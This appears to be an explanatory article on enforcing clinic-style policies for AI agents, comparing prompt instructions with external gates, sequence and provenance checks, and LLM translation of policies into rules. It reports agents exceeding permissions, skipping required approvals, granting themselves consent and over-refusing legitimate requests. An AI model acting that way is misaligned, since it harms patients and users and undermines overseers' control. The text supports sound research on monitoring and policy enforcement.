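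Working out what a whole set of rules requires can take much longer. Troquard and colleagues prove that deciding whether a duty follows from the rules is coNP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed counterexample, but no known algorithm is fast on every large set of rules. They also show that rules are always quick to process if every condition is the absence of something and every duty is positive. The curtain rule doesn't qualify because its condition is a request.

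A robot's task is usually easier than the worst case. If it knows whether each condition is true, and the duties are simple actions, it only has to find the rules that apply. Unknown facts make the task harder. Twenty unknown yes-or-no facts can combine in 1,048,576 ways, although good solvers rarely need to try them all.

### When a fact is missing

Many programs avoid this search by treating anything they can't prove as false. Troquard and colleagues' versions of the curtain rule, written in two logic-programming languages, do this. If the robot's camera fails and nothing records that the user is dressed, the program concludes that the user is undressed. The robot keeps the curtains closed and gives that as its reason, which is annoying but protects privacy.

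Suppose the programmer had named the predicate "undressed" instead of "dressed". If the camera failed, the program would have no record that the user was undressed, so the robot would open the curtains. The norm is the same under either name, but this arbitrary choice determines whether the user loses daylight or privacy when the camera fails.

Treating missing facts as false is called the closed-world assumption. It works for an airline's timetable because the airline lists all its flights, so a missing flight doesn't exist. The clinic's register is less complete, since a signed form may still be at the front desk. The agent can reasonably conclude that a patient hasn't refused if it has searched the register and found no refusal, but not if the register was offline.

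Cedar can skip a prohibition when a fact it depends on is missing, which could surprise the clinic. If the refusal rule reads a field called "refused" and a patient's record has no such field, Cedar reports an error and skips the rule. The message then goes out if a "permit" rule applies. One Cloud Please demonstrates this with a prohibition that depends on whether a request came through an administrators' network. The system left that value out when it should have set it to "false", so Cedar skipped the prohibition and allowed the request.

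Cedar's designers decided against denying every request that causes an error, because one faulty rule added to a hundred good ones could then stop an entire application. They provide a validator that can catch many such mistakes before the rules go into use. In the software company Redpanda's service, by contrast, a prohibition that causes an error blocks the request, according to the company's *Manage Access Policies*.

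Cedar's choice puts more weight on keeping services running, and Redpanda's on preventing wrongful access. An application must permit or deny every request, even one that no rule matches, as OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet* notes. ODRL doesn't specify what to do when no rule matches. In *Some Open Issues Concerning the Semantics of ODRL 2.2*, Bonatti, Fornara and Harth provisionally assume that the request should be denied.

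The clinic should choose a default for each kind of message. Blocking is sensible for a routine letter, because a day's delay does little harm and the agent can't take back a mistaken disclosure. In an emergency, an hour's delay could be worse than the disclosure. The decision component should also keep "unknown" separate from "false" for as long as possible. Some of XACML's methods, described in Axiomatics' *Combining algorithm*, return a plain "deny" both when an error occurs and when no rule matches. The clinic would then lose the reason for the denial, which it needs for its next step.

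### Duties after a breach

Suppose the agent has sent a patient's results to the wrong doctor. The clinic now has a duty to tell the patient, which it wouldn't have had if the agent had obeyed the rules. Philosophers call this a contrary-to-duty obligation. In 1963 Roderick Chisholm used four sentences to show that simple logics of obligation mishandle such duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* writes them in symbols, where O means "it ought to be that", g means that Jones goes to help his neighbours, and t means that he tells them he is coming.

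| | Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jones ought to go | O(g) |
| 2 | It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming | O(g → t) |
| 3 | If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming | ¬g → O(¬t) |
| 4 | He doesn't go | ¬g |

The four sentences are inconsistent in standard deontic logic, although they seem consistent. The logic treats a duty as something that holds in every ideal situation. In every such situation, Jones goes (sentence 1) and tells his neighbours if he goes (sentence 2), so he ought to tell them, or O(t). But he doesn't go (sentence 4), so by sentence 3 he also ought not to tell them, or O(¬t). An axiom of the logic rules out contradictory duties like these.

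The same conflict arises at the clinic if g means that the results go only to the right doctor and t means that the patient is not told of an error. After the mistake, the logic implies that the clinic both ought to tell her and ought not to.

Changing the formulas doesn't help much. Sentence 2 could become g → O(t), but that follows from Jones not going, because a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true. Sentence 3 could become O(¬g → ¬t), but that follows from his duty to go. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* objects that neither sentence follows from the others in ordinary language. Dropping the axiom against contradictory duties is worse, because in these logics one pair of contradictory duties makes everything both obligatory and forbidden. Thomason thinks no definitive solution has emerged because the paradox combines several problems.

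*On Chisholm's paradox* gives the most useful diagnosis for an agent, which is that our duties depend on the best world we can still reach, not on a perfect one. In a perfect world, the clinic would have no error to report. But the agent can't unsend the message, so the best world it can still reach is one where the patient knows about the error.

*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) handles such cases by giving norms weights and searching for the best decision. Once the results have gone to the wrong doctor, that breach counts equally against every option, so telling the patient is the agent's best option. The logic also separates what an agent believes from what is true, which matters because the agent can't report a mistake it hasn't noticed.

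A system that only allows or blocks actions can't enforce this duty. It checks an action only when the agent proposes one, so an agent that never tells the patient never fails a check. The clinic's policy would also block the notice, because it permits only messages that send results to another doctor. Bonatti and colleagues found a similar gap in ODRL, where an action that one policy requires may need permission under another. As a temporary solution, they treat the action as compliant with the policy that requires it.

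ODRL also has trouble with duties that come later. It defines a duty attached to a permission as something a person must do before using the permission. As a result, it can't easily express a rule that a company may collect personal data but must delete it within a month. The language for care robots is better suited to this, because its rules start from events:

```
when WrongRecipientFound then TellPatient within 24 hours
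```

To enforce this, the clinic needs a program that starts a timer when somebody discovers the error and alerts a staff member if the agent hasn't sent the notice in time. The clinic also needs a rule that permits the agent to send the notice.

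## Is telling the model the rules enough, or must something else check them?

The clinic now has a rule with three conditions, an exception for emergencies and a duty to report mistakes. It could write all this in plain English, put it in the agent's prompt and rely on the model to comply. That would take an afternoon and would also cover things no program can decide, such as how to be tactful with an anxious patient. Whether it works depends on whether the model gives priority to the right people's instructions and how reliably it follows them.

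### Whose instructions count

The text a model reads during a task comes from several parties, who may disagree. Developers therefore publish documents that rank instructions by their source, and train their models to respect the ranking. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in its October version, ranks them like this:

| Level | Source | What overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the document | Nothing |
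| System | OpenAI | Root rules |
| Developer | The company that builds an application on the model | Root and system rules |
| User | The person using the application | Anything above |
| Guideline | Defaults in the document, such as not swearing | Any instruction, even an implied one |
| No authority | Tool results, quoted text, the model's own messages | Doesn't count as an instruction |

When two instructions have the same level of authority, the later one replaces the earlier one, so the ranking combines two methods lawyers use to resolve conflicting rules. If two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, still describes levels of authority and hard rules that neither users nor developers can override.

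Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, generally gives most trust to Anthropic, then to operators (the companies that build on Claude), then to users, but says this is "not a strict hierarchy". Users have some entitlements that operators can't remove, and Claude may refuse if Anthropic asks for something unethical. Operators can extend more trust to users, but never more than they have themselves, much like the rule that each delegation must be no wider than the one before. Claude should treat instructions in tool results, or in the output of its own subagents, as information, not commands.

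These rankings leave out most of the distinctions the clinic needs. The clinic is the developer or operator, and everyone who types a request is a user, so Dr Lee and the receptionist have the same rank. The patient isn't in the ranking. If she withdraws her consent by e-mail, the model receives her message as a tool result with no authority, even though it changes what the clinic may do. The clinic has to add these distinctions to its own prompt, and the model has to apply them correctly to every message.

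### Do models respect roles and permissions?

Early tests were discouraging. In 2025 Sanyal and colleagues released OrgAccess, a benchmark built on invented organisations with ranks and permissions. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) reports that even GPT-4.1, a strong model at the time, struggled with OrgAccess when several access rules interacted.

Klisura and colleagues used databases because they wanted permissions that a program could verify. They took two collections of questions that models answer by writing database queries, and gave each of the 233 databases four roles. One role could see everything, one only some tables, one every table but only some columns, and one very little. In the first design, the model read the policy and had to write a query if the role allowed it and refuse otherwise. In a second design, one model wrote the query without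 seeing the policy, and another compared the query with the policy. The table gives the results on the first collection, without worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Forbidden requests let through, one step | Forbidden requests let through, with verifier | Refusal score, one step | Refusal score, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 29% | 14% | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 14B) | 8% | 13% | 0.83 | 0.88 |
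| LLaMA 3.1 | 42% | 12% | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 16% | 0.60 | 0.87 |

The refusal score (F₁) combines the share of forbidden requests the model refused with the share of its refusals that were correct. DeepSeek-R1 let more requests through with the verifier, but without it the model had refused many legitimate ones. Longer and more complex policies made every design less reliable.

The verifier had an easier job than the model working alone, because it only had to list the tables and columns in a query and compare them with the permitted ones. It still missed about one forbidden request in seven. An ordinary program does that comparison without errors, and the researchers used one to work out the right answers.

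Training doesn't remove the problem either. In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) trained six models to answer or refuse requests according to which of a company's 20 roles the user held. On one dataset, the models still answered 24% to 34% of unauthorised requests and refused 17% to 23% of authorised ones. The test was harsh, because a program had divided the requests among the roles by topic and the models had to infer the boundaries from examples.

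Those models are old and mostly small. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop or a phone company and must follow the company's written policy. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each received the full policy in words, and an outside check blocked forbidden actions. Over four attempts at each task, the check had to block at least one action in 33 of the 150 airline model-task pairs and 72 of the 342 retail pairs. All three models have stronger successors, which may break fewer rules. But a clinic that sends 200 messages a day would still average two violations a day if its agent complied 99% of the time.

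### A condition on one call

The simplest outside check looks at one proposed action and the current records. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, call such a check a gate and define it as a function:

g(tool, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

One of their gates for the airline tasks stops the agent from cancelling a booking unless the fare, timing, insurance and flown segments make it eligible. Another blocks any change to the number of passengers, which the airline never permits. The gates don't use a language model or change the database. When a gate rejects a call, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent can try something else.

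LeanGuard, which Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe, combines many such conditions. Its policies contain permits (p), requirements (r) and prohibitions (f), and it allows a call exactly when

(p₁ ∨ p₂ ∨ …) ∧ (r₁ ∧ r₂ ∧ …) ∧ ¬(f₁ ∨ f₂ ∨ …) ∧ no errors

LeanGuard allows a call only if at least one permit applies, every relevant requirement holds, and no prohibition applies. It also denies the call if a record is absent or unreadable. Reddy and colleagues instead let a call through when a gate crashes, so that a programming error can't block legitimate work.

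The rules are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Sankar and colleagues proved that the rule engine always reaches the decision that the policy's mathematical definition requires. The proof does not cover the rules themselves.

### A condition on the order of calls

Some actions are right only after others. If a user says "refund the person who sent me money last week", nobody can list the correct recipient and amount in advance, because the agent has to find them in the transaction history. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, therefore write policies as patterns over whole sequences of calls. A full stop means "then", a plus sign means "or", an asterisk means "any number of times", and two vertical bars mean that two errands may mix in any order. The sign @ stores the result of a call, so that later conditions can refer to it. The clinic could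 write:

```
open_result@r . send(to="cardiology", file=PREDICATE(is_r))
```

Under the pattern, the agent must open a result before it sends anything. It may then send only one message, to the cardiology department, and the attached file must be the one it opened.

While the agent works, Sapien keeps track of every way the calls so far could fit the user's request. Suppose a user asks the agent to forward an invoice from Acme and answer Bob's question, and the agent searches the mailbox twice. At first, either search could belong to either task, so Sapien keeps both readings. When the agent forwards the Acme invoice, only one reading still fits, and Sapien drops the other.

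Like Conseca, Sapien has a language model write a new policy for each request, but it can also handle instructions such as "do the tasks on my to-do list". Sapien leaves a gap in the policy, lets the agent fetch the list, and then generates rules for the tasks on it. The user has in effect made the list part of the instruction.

Agents completed slightly fewer tasks under these policies. On 97 short tasks, agents with Sapien completed one to five fewer than unrestricted agents, depending on the model. On 20 longer tasks, each run with four models, agents with Sapien completed 43 of 80 runs and unrestricted agents completed 45. Many of the failures came from wrong guesses about data. In one case, the policy required "London Luxury Hotel", the name in the user's request, but the name in the database was "London Luxury".

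LeanGuard checks the sequence of events by looking back from each call. Its operators are PREVIOUS (something held at the last relevant event), ONCE (something happened earlier) and SINCE (something has stayed true since an earlier event). A rule can apply them to a single conversation, person or record, so that "the last time the agent read this order" doesn't match a read of a different order.

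### A condition on where information came from

An e-mail can pass both kinds of check and still contain something it shouldn't, because the agent may have paraphrased a confidential file. To catch this, a check needs information about what the e-mail was based on.

Palumbo and colleagues' system, FORGE, records every message, tool call and tool result in a graph, with a link from each event to the events that may have influenced it. Policies are written in Datalog, the simple logic language that researchers also used for the survey rules on student data. A version for the clinic might be:

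```
Private(e) :- PsychotherapyNote(e).
Private(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Private(f).
Deny(a)    :- SendOutside(a), Private(a).
```

The sign `:-` means "if". Suppose one agent reads a psychotherapy note and drafts a letter, and a second agent e-mails the letter to another hospital. The first line makes the note private. The second line makes the letter private because it depends on the note, and the e-mail private because it depends on the letter. The third line blocks the e-mail. The second line can apply any number of times, so the e-mail is blocked no matter how many agents handled the text in between.

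FORGE cautiously assumes that whatever a model writes depends on everything the model has read in the conversation, because nobody can see which parts it used. FORGE would therefore also block an agent that opened the note and ignored it.

The same graph can show whether an approval belongs to the agent that relies on it. Palumbo and colleagues tested this on a system of five agents that looks for links between drugs and side effects. Each agent needed a supervisor's approval for its own session before querying a government database of drug labels. When this rule was only in their prompts, GPT-4.1 agents broke it 40 times, at least once in each of the 15 trials. With FORGE, no agent got label data without approval. FORGE blocked 40 attempts, and the agents then registered for approval and tried again. They reached the right conclusion in all 15 trials with or without FORGE, though the average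 trial took 67 seconds with it, up from 59.

### The clinic's rule on a busy morning

The clinic's complete policy needs all three kinds of condition:

```
permit send(m, now) if
    authority_ok(m, now) and context_ok(m, now)
    and (consent_ok(m, now)
         or (emergency(m.patient, now) and not refused(m)))

forbid send(m, now) if
    the agent has not opened every result in m
        since that result last changed
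    or m has already gone out, or may have
    or m depends on a medical record that m.recipient may not see
```

In this version, a prohibition beats a permission, and a refusal beats an emergency.

At 9:00 Dr Lee logs in and asks the agent to send Mrs Ward's potassium result to her cardiologist with a covering letter. Dr Lee is responsible for Mrs Ward, who has agreed to let the cardiologist have her results for treatment.

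| Time | What happens | Decision | Condition that decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:02 | The agent opens the result | Allow | Reading is within its permissions |
| 9:04 | It tries to send the result to Mrs Ward's dermatologist | Block | One call: neither the request nor the consent covers this recipient |
| 9:10 | The laboratory corrects the result | – | – |
| 9:12 | The agent tries to send the cardiologist a letter with the old figure | Block | Order: it hasn't opened the result since the correction |
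| 9:13 | It opens the corrected result | Allow | Reading is within its permissions |
| 9:16 | A drafting agent writes a new letter using Mrs Ward's whole file, and the first agent tries to send it | Block | Origin: the letter depends on old psychotherapy notes |
| 9:25 | Both agents start new sessions, open only the corrected result and the referral, and send a letter | Allow | All conditions hold |
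| 9:26 | The hospital's portal doesn't confirm receipt, so the agent tries again | Block | Order: the message may already have gone out |

At 9:12 the patient, recipient, consent and request are all correct, and the problem is visible only in the history of the result. At 9:16 the sending agent's own history is also in order. The psychotherapy notes appear only in the drafting agent's history, so the check has to trace the letter back through both agents.

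Starting again at 9:25 was necessary because the rejected letter was still in the sending agent's conversation. FORGE would have treated everything that agent wrote afterwards, even a shorter letter, as dependent on the notes. The rule about repeats, by contrast, has to look across sessions, or a new session would let the agent send the same message twice. LeanGuard handles the uncertainty at 9:26 by recording each message before it goes out. If no answer arrives, the record stays, and the agent can't simply repeat the action.

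### Who supplies the facts?

Every decision in the table relied on a record. Suppose Mrs Ward mentioned a rash on the phone that morning, and at 9:04 the agent took this as agreement and added `patient_agreed = true` to its call. If the decision component accepted that field, the agent would be granting its own permission. The model's statement that somebody agreed is only a claim, so the check must use evidence that the model can't write.

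LeanGuard takes its facts from the company's database and its own log of earlier events, never from the wording of a call or text that a tool returned. When a customer has to confirm an action, separate software shows the exact details and records the answer. The confirmation can be used only once, and only for those details and the state of the record at that moment. If the order changes in the meantime, the customer has to confirm again.

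Somebody or something still has to turn a conversation into such a record. In the LeanGuard experiments, another language model stood in for the confirmation screen, and it sometimes recorded a confirmation wrongly. The proof about the rule engine doesn't cover that step. The clinic should have patients confirm through its portal, or have staff enter what they said. Likewise, a clinician should set the predicate "emergency" from a logged-in account, because an agent could infer an emergency from any e-mail that sounded urgent.

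The right source for a check also depends on the fact being checked. Palumbo and colleagues' airline policy forbids adding luggage to a booking unless the customer has asked for it, and only the customer's words can show whether they did. But the customer is a poor source for when a booking was made. In one airline task, a customer gives a false booking time to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Reddy and colleagues report that agents with gates handled this task correctly in 16 of 16 runs, because the gate looked up the booking. Agents without gates handled it correctly in at most 1 of 16.

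Palumbo and colleagues say their guarantee holds only if the records are accurate and every relevant action passes through the check. Ordinary conversation can easily bypass that check. When a caller asks the clinic's agent about a result, the agent may answer in the chat without calling a tool and so without being checked. The clinic could prevent this by treating each reply as a message that needs permission, but replies would be somewhat slower.

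### Forbidden by which policy?

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on 278 τ²-bench tasks with five Qwen models small enough to run on modest hardware. Without a guard, the agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls that changed records, in 28 of the 1,390 runs. With LeanGuard, they carried out none.

"Forbidden" here means forbidden by the Lean policy, and LeanGuard runs only the calls that policy allows, so its zero follows from the design. Of the 33 forbidden calls in the unguarded runs, 14 involved the wrong state, such as a booking that no longer qualified, 17 involved the wrong order, such as changing a phone line before identifying the customer, and 3 were actions the policy never allows (one call counts twice). A guard without rules about order would have missed about half. The true total is probably higher than 33, because the unguarded runs left no confirmation records and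 the count therefore excludes changes made without the customer's agreement.

The prose policy is the better standard because it is what the company asked for, while the Lean version covers only the parts that a check on tool calls can enforce. The results are less clear when measured against the prose policy. A language model read the runs and judged whether the agent had broken it.

| | Unguarded | LeanGuard, bare refusal | LeanGuard, with reasons |
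|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls carried out, by the Lean policy | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs with a violation, by the judge's reading of the prose | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The guard removed between a third and two fifths of the violations counted by the judge. Some of the rest broke requirements that nobody had encoded, and some came from wrong confirmation records. Others were the judge's mistakes. For example, it flagged 18 cases in which an agent had switched on roaming, although the policy allowed this and the records showed that the customer's phone was abroad. The true rate under LeanGuard could therefore be well below 6%, but nobody knows how many violations the judge missed.

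Most blocked actions should stay blocked, but giving the agents reasons helped them correct some of the others. After a bare refusal, they often repeated the same call, and they later completed 5.5% of the blocked actions properly. This rose to 9.1% when LeanGuard named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm.

Sankar and colleagues also had Lean search for a permitted version of a blocked call, such as refunding an order to the original payment method instead of another one. For 88 of 252 calls with a wrong value, Lean found an alternative and proved it was permitted, typically in two milliseconds. They ran this search only on stored logs, so no agent has used it yet. A clinic would want to be careful with it, because a permitted recipient isn't necessarily the one Dr Lee meant.

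### How blocking an action can help the task

Reddy and colleagues found that adding a guard helped an agent complete more of the airline tasks. GPT-4o-mini completed 42.0% of them with four gates and 29.6% without them, and a repetition with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain.

The reason is that the airline's tools carry out any well-formed request. If the agent cancels a booking that doesn't qualify, the tool reports success, the agent tells the customer the cancellation worked, and the database is now wrong. Silent errors like this made up 78% of the failures. The benchmark compares the final database with the correct one, so a single wrongful cancellation fails the whole task. A gate turns the silent error into a visible refusal, which gives the agent another chance to do the right thing. The gain was concentrated in tasks where a gate blocked a request at least once,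 and the success rate on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. Reliability improved even more, with the chance that five attempts at a task would all succeed rising from 8% to 26%.

"Forbidden" has a different meaning in this experiment. The researchers wrote the gates from the airline's prose policy, then compared each blocked call with the benchmark's solution to the task. The cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, none of which were in the correct solution. The luggage gate blocked 42 calls, 40 of which were in the correct solution. The luggage gate was as deterministic as the cancellation gate, but the calls it blocked were nearly always correct. The researchers wrote and tested the gates on the same 50 tasks, so the gates might do less well on new ones.

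Results from three groups on the same benchmark fit together fairly well:

| Tasks completed, without and with the check | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | 29.6% → 42.0% | 62.5% → 57.8% (eight tasks) |
| Sankar and colleagues, with reasons | 68.8% → 71.2% | 73.9% → 66.0% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | 74.7% → 81.5% | 86.3% → 87.4% |

The checks helped most in the airline tasks, where the tools accept forbidden requests. The retail tools already refuse many forbidden requests, so an extra check adds little and can still block legitimate ones. Reddy and colleagues attribute most of the loss to a programming error in their retail gates. LeanGuard enforced a retail rule stricter than the written policy, which may account for part of its loss.

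Stronger models can benefit as well. Reddy and colleagues report a rise from 61.2% to 71.6% for GPT-5.2 on the airline tasks, though they haven't repeated that test. Palumbo and colleagues found a similar gain for GPT-5.2, from 63.0% to 77.5%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. Their agents kept the written policy in the prompt throughout, which is sensible because a model that knows the rules can plan for them instead of discovering each one when an action is refused. Even so, some agents don't recover from a refusal. In one airline task, the same gate repeatedly blocked GPT-4o-mini, which failed all five attempts.

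### When a condition needs understanding

The main argument for using a language model as a judge is that it can often assess things a gate can't, such as whether a letter fairly summarizes a patient's notes or whether a test result is relevant to a heart condition. It can also handle wording and situations that nobody listed in advance.

A language model judge can match fixed rules when the facts have already been established. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) compared a logic program, hand-written scoring and a language model on 20 scenarios in which an agent tried to use a tool for a task. All three received the same structured facts, such as what the tool could read and where it could send data, and got every scenario right. Twenty scenarios are too few to rule out a fair number of errors, but the result suggests that the method of deciding matters less than good facts and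 a complete policy. Removing the rules about combinations of actions substantially reduced performance.

Where a program can decide, though, it gives the same answer every time, as an auditor would want. It also can't overlook a record it was programmed to read, as LeanGuard's judge did with the phones abroad. And it adds little delay, since FORGE's decisions typically took less than a thousandth of a second.

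Sapien checks most conditions with ordinary code, but a policy can also put a yes-or-no question to a judge. If a user asks the agent to send Alice a summary of a file, code checks that the agent has read the file and that the message is addressed to Alice. The judge then sees only the file and the draft, and decides whether the draft summarises the file. Its answer can only narrow what the code already allows, so a mistaken "yes" might let a poor summary through but can't let it go to anyone else. A mistaken "no" stops useful work, as in one of the benchmark tasks, where a judge rejected a change to a rent "standing order" because the bank had stored it as a single payment.

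The clinic could treat the last condition of context_ok the same way. Once the other conditions hold, a judge would read the referral and the list of attached results and decide whether a cardiologist treating this patient would need each result. If the answer is "no", the agent would ask Dr Lee. The clinic should log the question, the documents and the answer, because running the judge again might give a different answer.

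If the clinic wants to make exceptions to the block at 9:16, Dr Lee should read the letter. Using a judge there too would save both agents from starting again whenever it found nothing from the psychotherapy notes in the letter, but the judge would then be lifting a prohibition instead of adding a condition. If it missed a sentence, that part of the notes would reach the cardiologist.

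## Can language models translate written policies into rules?

The clinic's policy took a lot of careful work, and it covers only one kind of message. A hospital with hundreds of pages of policy might prefer to have a language model translate them into rules. Models can do this quickly, and the rules usually run, but it is harder to tell whether they are faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which a rule means the same as the norm it came from.

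### One sentence, step by step

Suppose a handbook contains this sentence: "Test results may go to another doctor only if the patient has agreed, and psychotherapy notes only if she has agreed in writing."

The usual pipeline first splits the text into single requirements, here one about test results and one about psychotherapy notes. Next, somebody chooses the vocabulary, which is the list of facts and actions that rules may mention. This can expose requirements that the system can't express. If the clinic's software doesn't record whether consent was in writing, no faithful rule is possible until somebody adds that field. The model then drafts the rules:

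```
forbid send if message.type = test_result
    and not patient.agreed

forbid send if message.type = psychotherapy_note
    and not patient.agreed
```

The second rule omits the words "in writing". Both rules also treat agreement as a single fact about the patient, so a woman who agreed to share her results with her cardiologist counts as having agreed to share them with every doctor. In *AUTOCEDAR*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) give a similar example from a music app. If the vocabulary records only that a user is a "band member", and not which band they belong to, a rule that lets band members download an album lets members of every other band download it too. They point out that no later check in their system can detect this mistake, so a reviewer has to catch it in the vocabulary.

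A program now checks the draft for misspelt fields, rules that could never apply, and rules that contradict each other. Next comes back-translation: a template or a model turns each rule into ordinary English without seeing the handbook, because a model that could see it might copy its wording and hide a mistake. The second rule becomes "Nobody may send psychotherapy notes unless the patient has agreed", and a person or another model compares this with the handbook. Finally, somebody runs the rules on cases with known answers.

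The table shows how these checks would handle the two mistakes above and a third, in which the model skips the psychotherapy notes.

| Check | No rule for the notes | "In writing" lost | Recipient lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match each requirement to a rule | Caught, if the splitting was right | Missed | Missed |
| Syntax and contradictions | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Back-translation and comparison | Missed, because there is no rule to translate | Caught | Probably missed, because "agreed" reads the same in both |
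| Test cases | Caught with the right case | Caught with the right case | Caught with the right case |

Test cases look like the best option in the table, but someone has to think of each case, such as a patient who consented by telephone or who consented to one doctor but not another.

Palumbo and colleagues use a pipeline of this kind to translate policies for FORGE, their system that traces where information came from. One of their requirements forbids sending information outside if the message "is influenced by untrusted input and carries sensitive data". The translation has one condition for each part:

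```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

After a language model translates a policy into rules, some researchers check that every requirement has a rule and that the text justifies every rule. They acknowledge that the translation isn't formally guaranteed to be correct, because the model may omit a clause, invent a rule or misstate a condition. A failed check can also mean that the original policy was ambiguous.

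### Rules that can't work

A program can find some bad rules without understanding the policy. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model to extract rules from the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The model went through each policy five times. Ordinary code then compared the candidate rules with a list of the agent's tools and the inputs each tool accepts. It found structural defects in 29 of 79 airline candidates (37%) and 7 of 53 retail candidates (13%).

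For example, the retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start. The model wrote a rule that blocked every tool before authentication, including the two tools that authenticate customers, so no conversation could have proceeded. In the airline policy, the model applied a confirmation requirement to eight read-only tools, so the agent would have needed the customer's approval to look up a flight. The program repaired both rules by removing the tools they should not have covered. In a separate run without any of these checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function.

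A rule can also run without errors but misstate the policy. The phone company's policy says to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The model turned this into a ban on sending payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. The ban passed every structural check. Yu and colleagues caught it by replaying recordings of an agent working without rules. In the successful runs, the ban would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests.

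The replay missed a subtler error. The airline lets customers change the cabin in a basic economy booking, but not the flights. The same tool makes both changes, and the extracted rule blocks both. The hand-written rules that Yu and colleagues used for comparison contain the same mistake, so comparing the two sets doesn't reveal it. Another language model, given the full policy and the conversations, exposed the error by marking some of the refusals as wrong.

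### What "validated" can mean

*Text2NGAC* (2026) measured how many errors of meaning five structural tests can catch. The system translates policy documents into graphs for Next Generation Access Control, a standard for storing users, objects and policies together. Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) describe the tests in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*. Every sentence must appear in the graph, every link must connect the right types of nodes, no rule may both allow and deny the same access, every duty must have a trigger and a response, and no rule may appear twice.

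The researchers planted 120 errors in correct graphs, each time replacing a resource with a broader one. For example, if a sentence let a user see a patient's medical identifier, the altered graph might let the user see the patient's whole record. The five tests caught 11 of the 120 errors, or 9.2%.

All 120 errors gave people too much access. Tests of a graph's form are especially bad at catching that kind of error, so the result isn't a detection rate for errors in general. But excessive access is about the worst error an access policy can contain. A policy could pass all five tests and still allow access to every patient's record, so if a vendor calls a generated policy "validated", the buyer should ask which tests it passed.

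Habib and colleagues added back-translation to their next system. A fixed template turns each rule back into English, and a language model compares the result with the source sentence. This caught 109 of the same 120 errors and wrongly flagged 2.3% of 610 correct permissions. The researchers then added five other kinds of error, such as naming the wrong person or turning a permission into a prohibition. Across all six kinds, the check caught 94.6% of 650 errors.

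It did somewhat worse on mistakes that the new system had made by itself. The researchers found errors in 31 of 714 translated sentences. Back-translation and five simple pattern checks flagged 75 sentences for human review, including 26 of the 31 with errors. The pattern checks were necessary because the most common mistake left no rule to translate back. In 18 sentences, the system had recorded only that one thing was part of another and had missed a permission or duty.

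Four of the 31 errors were rules that had lost a condition. The checks missed three of those four, probably because a rule without its condition still looks a lot like the sentence it came from. This is a problem for a policy like the clinic's, where consent, authority and context are all conditions.

A condition can also disappear after a correct translation. Habib and colleagues loaded their rules into the Policy Machine, software that enforces such graphs but can't check conditions. A plain export would have granted 98 of the 715 permissions unconditionally, even though the text attached conditions to them. They therefore recommend leaving conditional permissions out of the export and having the application check them. The Policy Machine gave the expected answer to all 390 test requests, but the researchers had worked out those answers from the translated graph, so a mistranslated graph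 could also have passed.

### Matching the annotator and matching the text

Habib and colleagues scored the same translations in two ways. The rules exactly matched a human annotator's version for 30% to 64% of sentences, depending on which of four collections was tested. But the researchers judged the rules faithful for 95.7% of all 714 sentences.

Both figures can be right because exact matching counts every difference from the annotator's version as an error, even writing `appointment_details` where the annotator wrote `appointment_detail`. The annotator also has to choose how to represent a sentence like "The system displays the list", which could be a duty to display the list or just a statement that the system contains one. On 54 sentences about a conference system, a simpler method matched the annotator for 74%, helped by examples that followed the annotator's conventions, but was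 faithful for only 80%. The new system matched for 30% and was faithful for all 54.

The 95.7% figure comes from the researchers' own marking, which they did in a single pass with help from a language model. They shuffled the translations and hid which system had produced each one, which makes the comparison between systems fairer but doesn't make the standard stricter. They also counted a translation as faithful if it had only a "minor problem", such as a name that was too general. Such a name can give people too much access, which is the same error that the 120 altered graphs contained. Only 77.0% of the translations had no problems. For rules that software will enforce, the relevant figure is probably between 77% and 95.7%, depending on how many of the minor problems widen somebody's access.

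If a trusted formal version already exists, a solver can check whether a new translation is logically equivalent to it, so the translation isn't penalised for arranging the same conditions differently. In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026) also use this test to compare translations with one another. They have a model translate the same text ten times and group the equivalent translations. When the translations are spread over many groups, the most common one is less reliable, so a clinic could send those sentences to a person. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a model can misread a sentence the same way ten times.

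### Agreeing on the limits first

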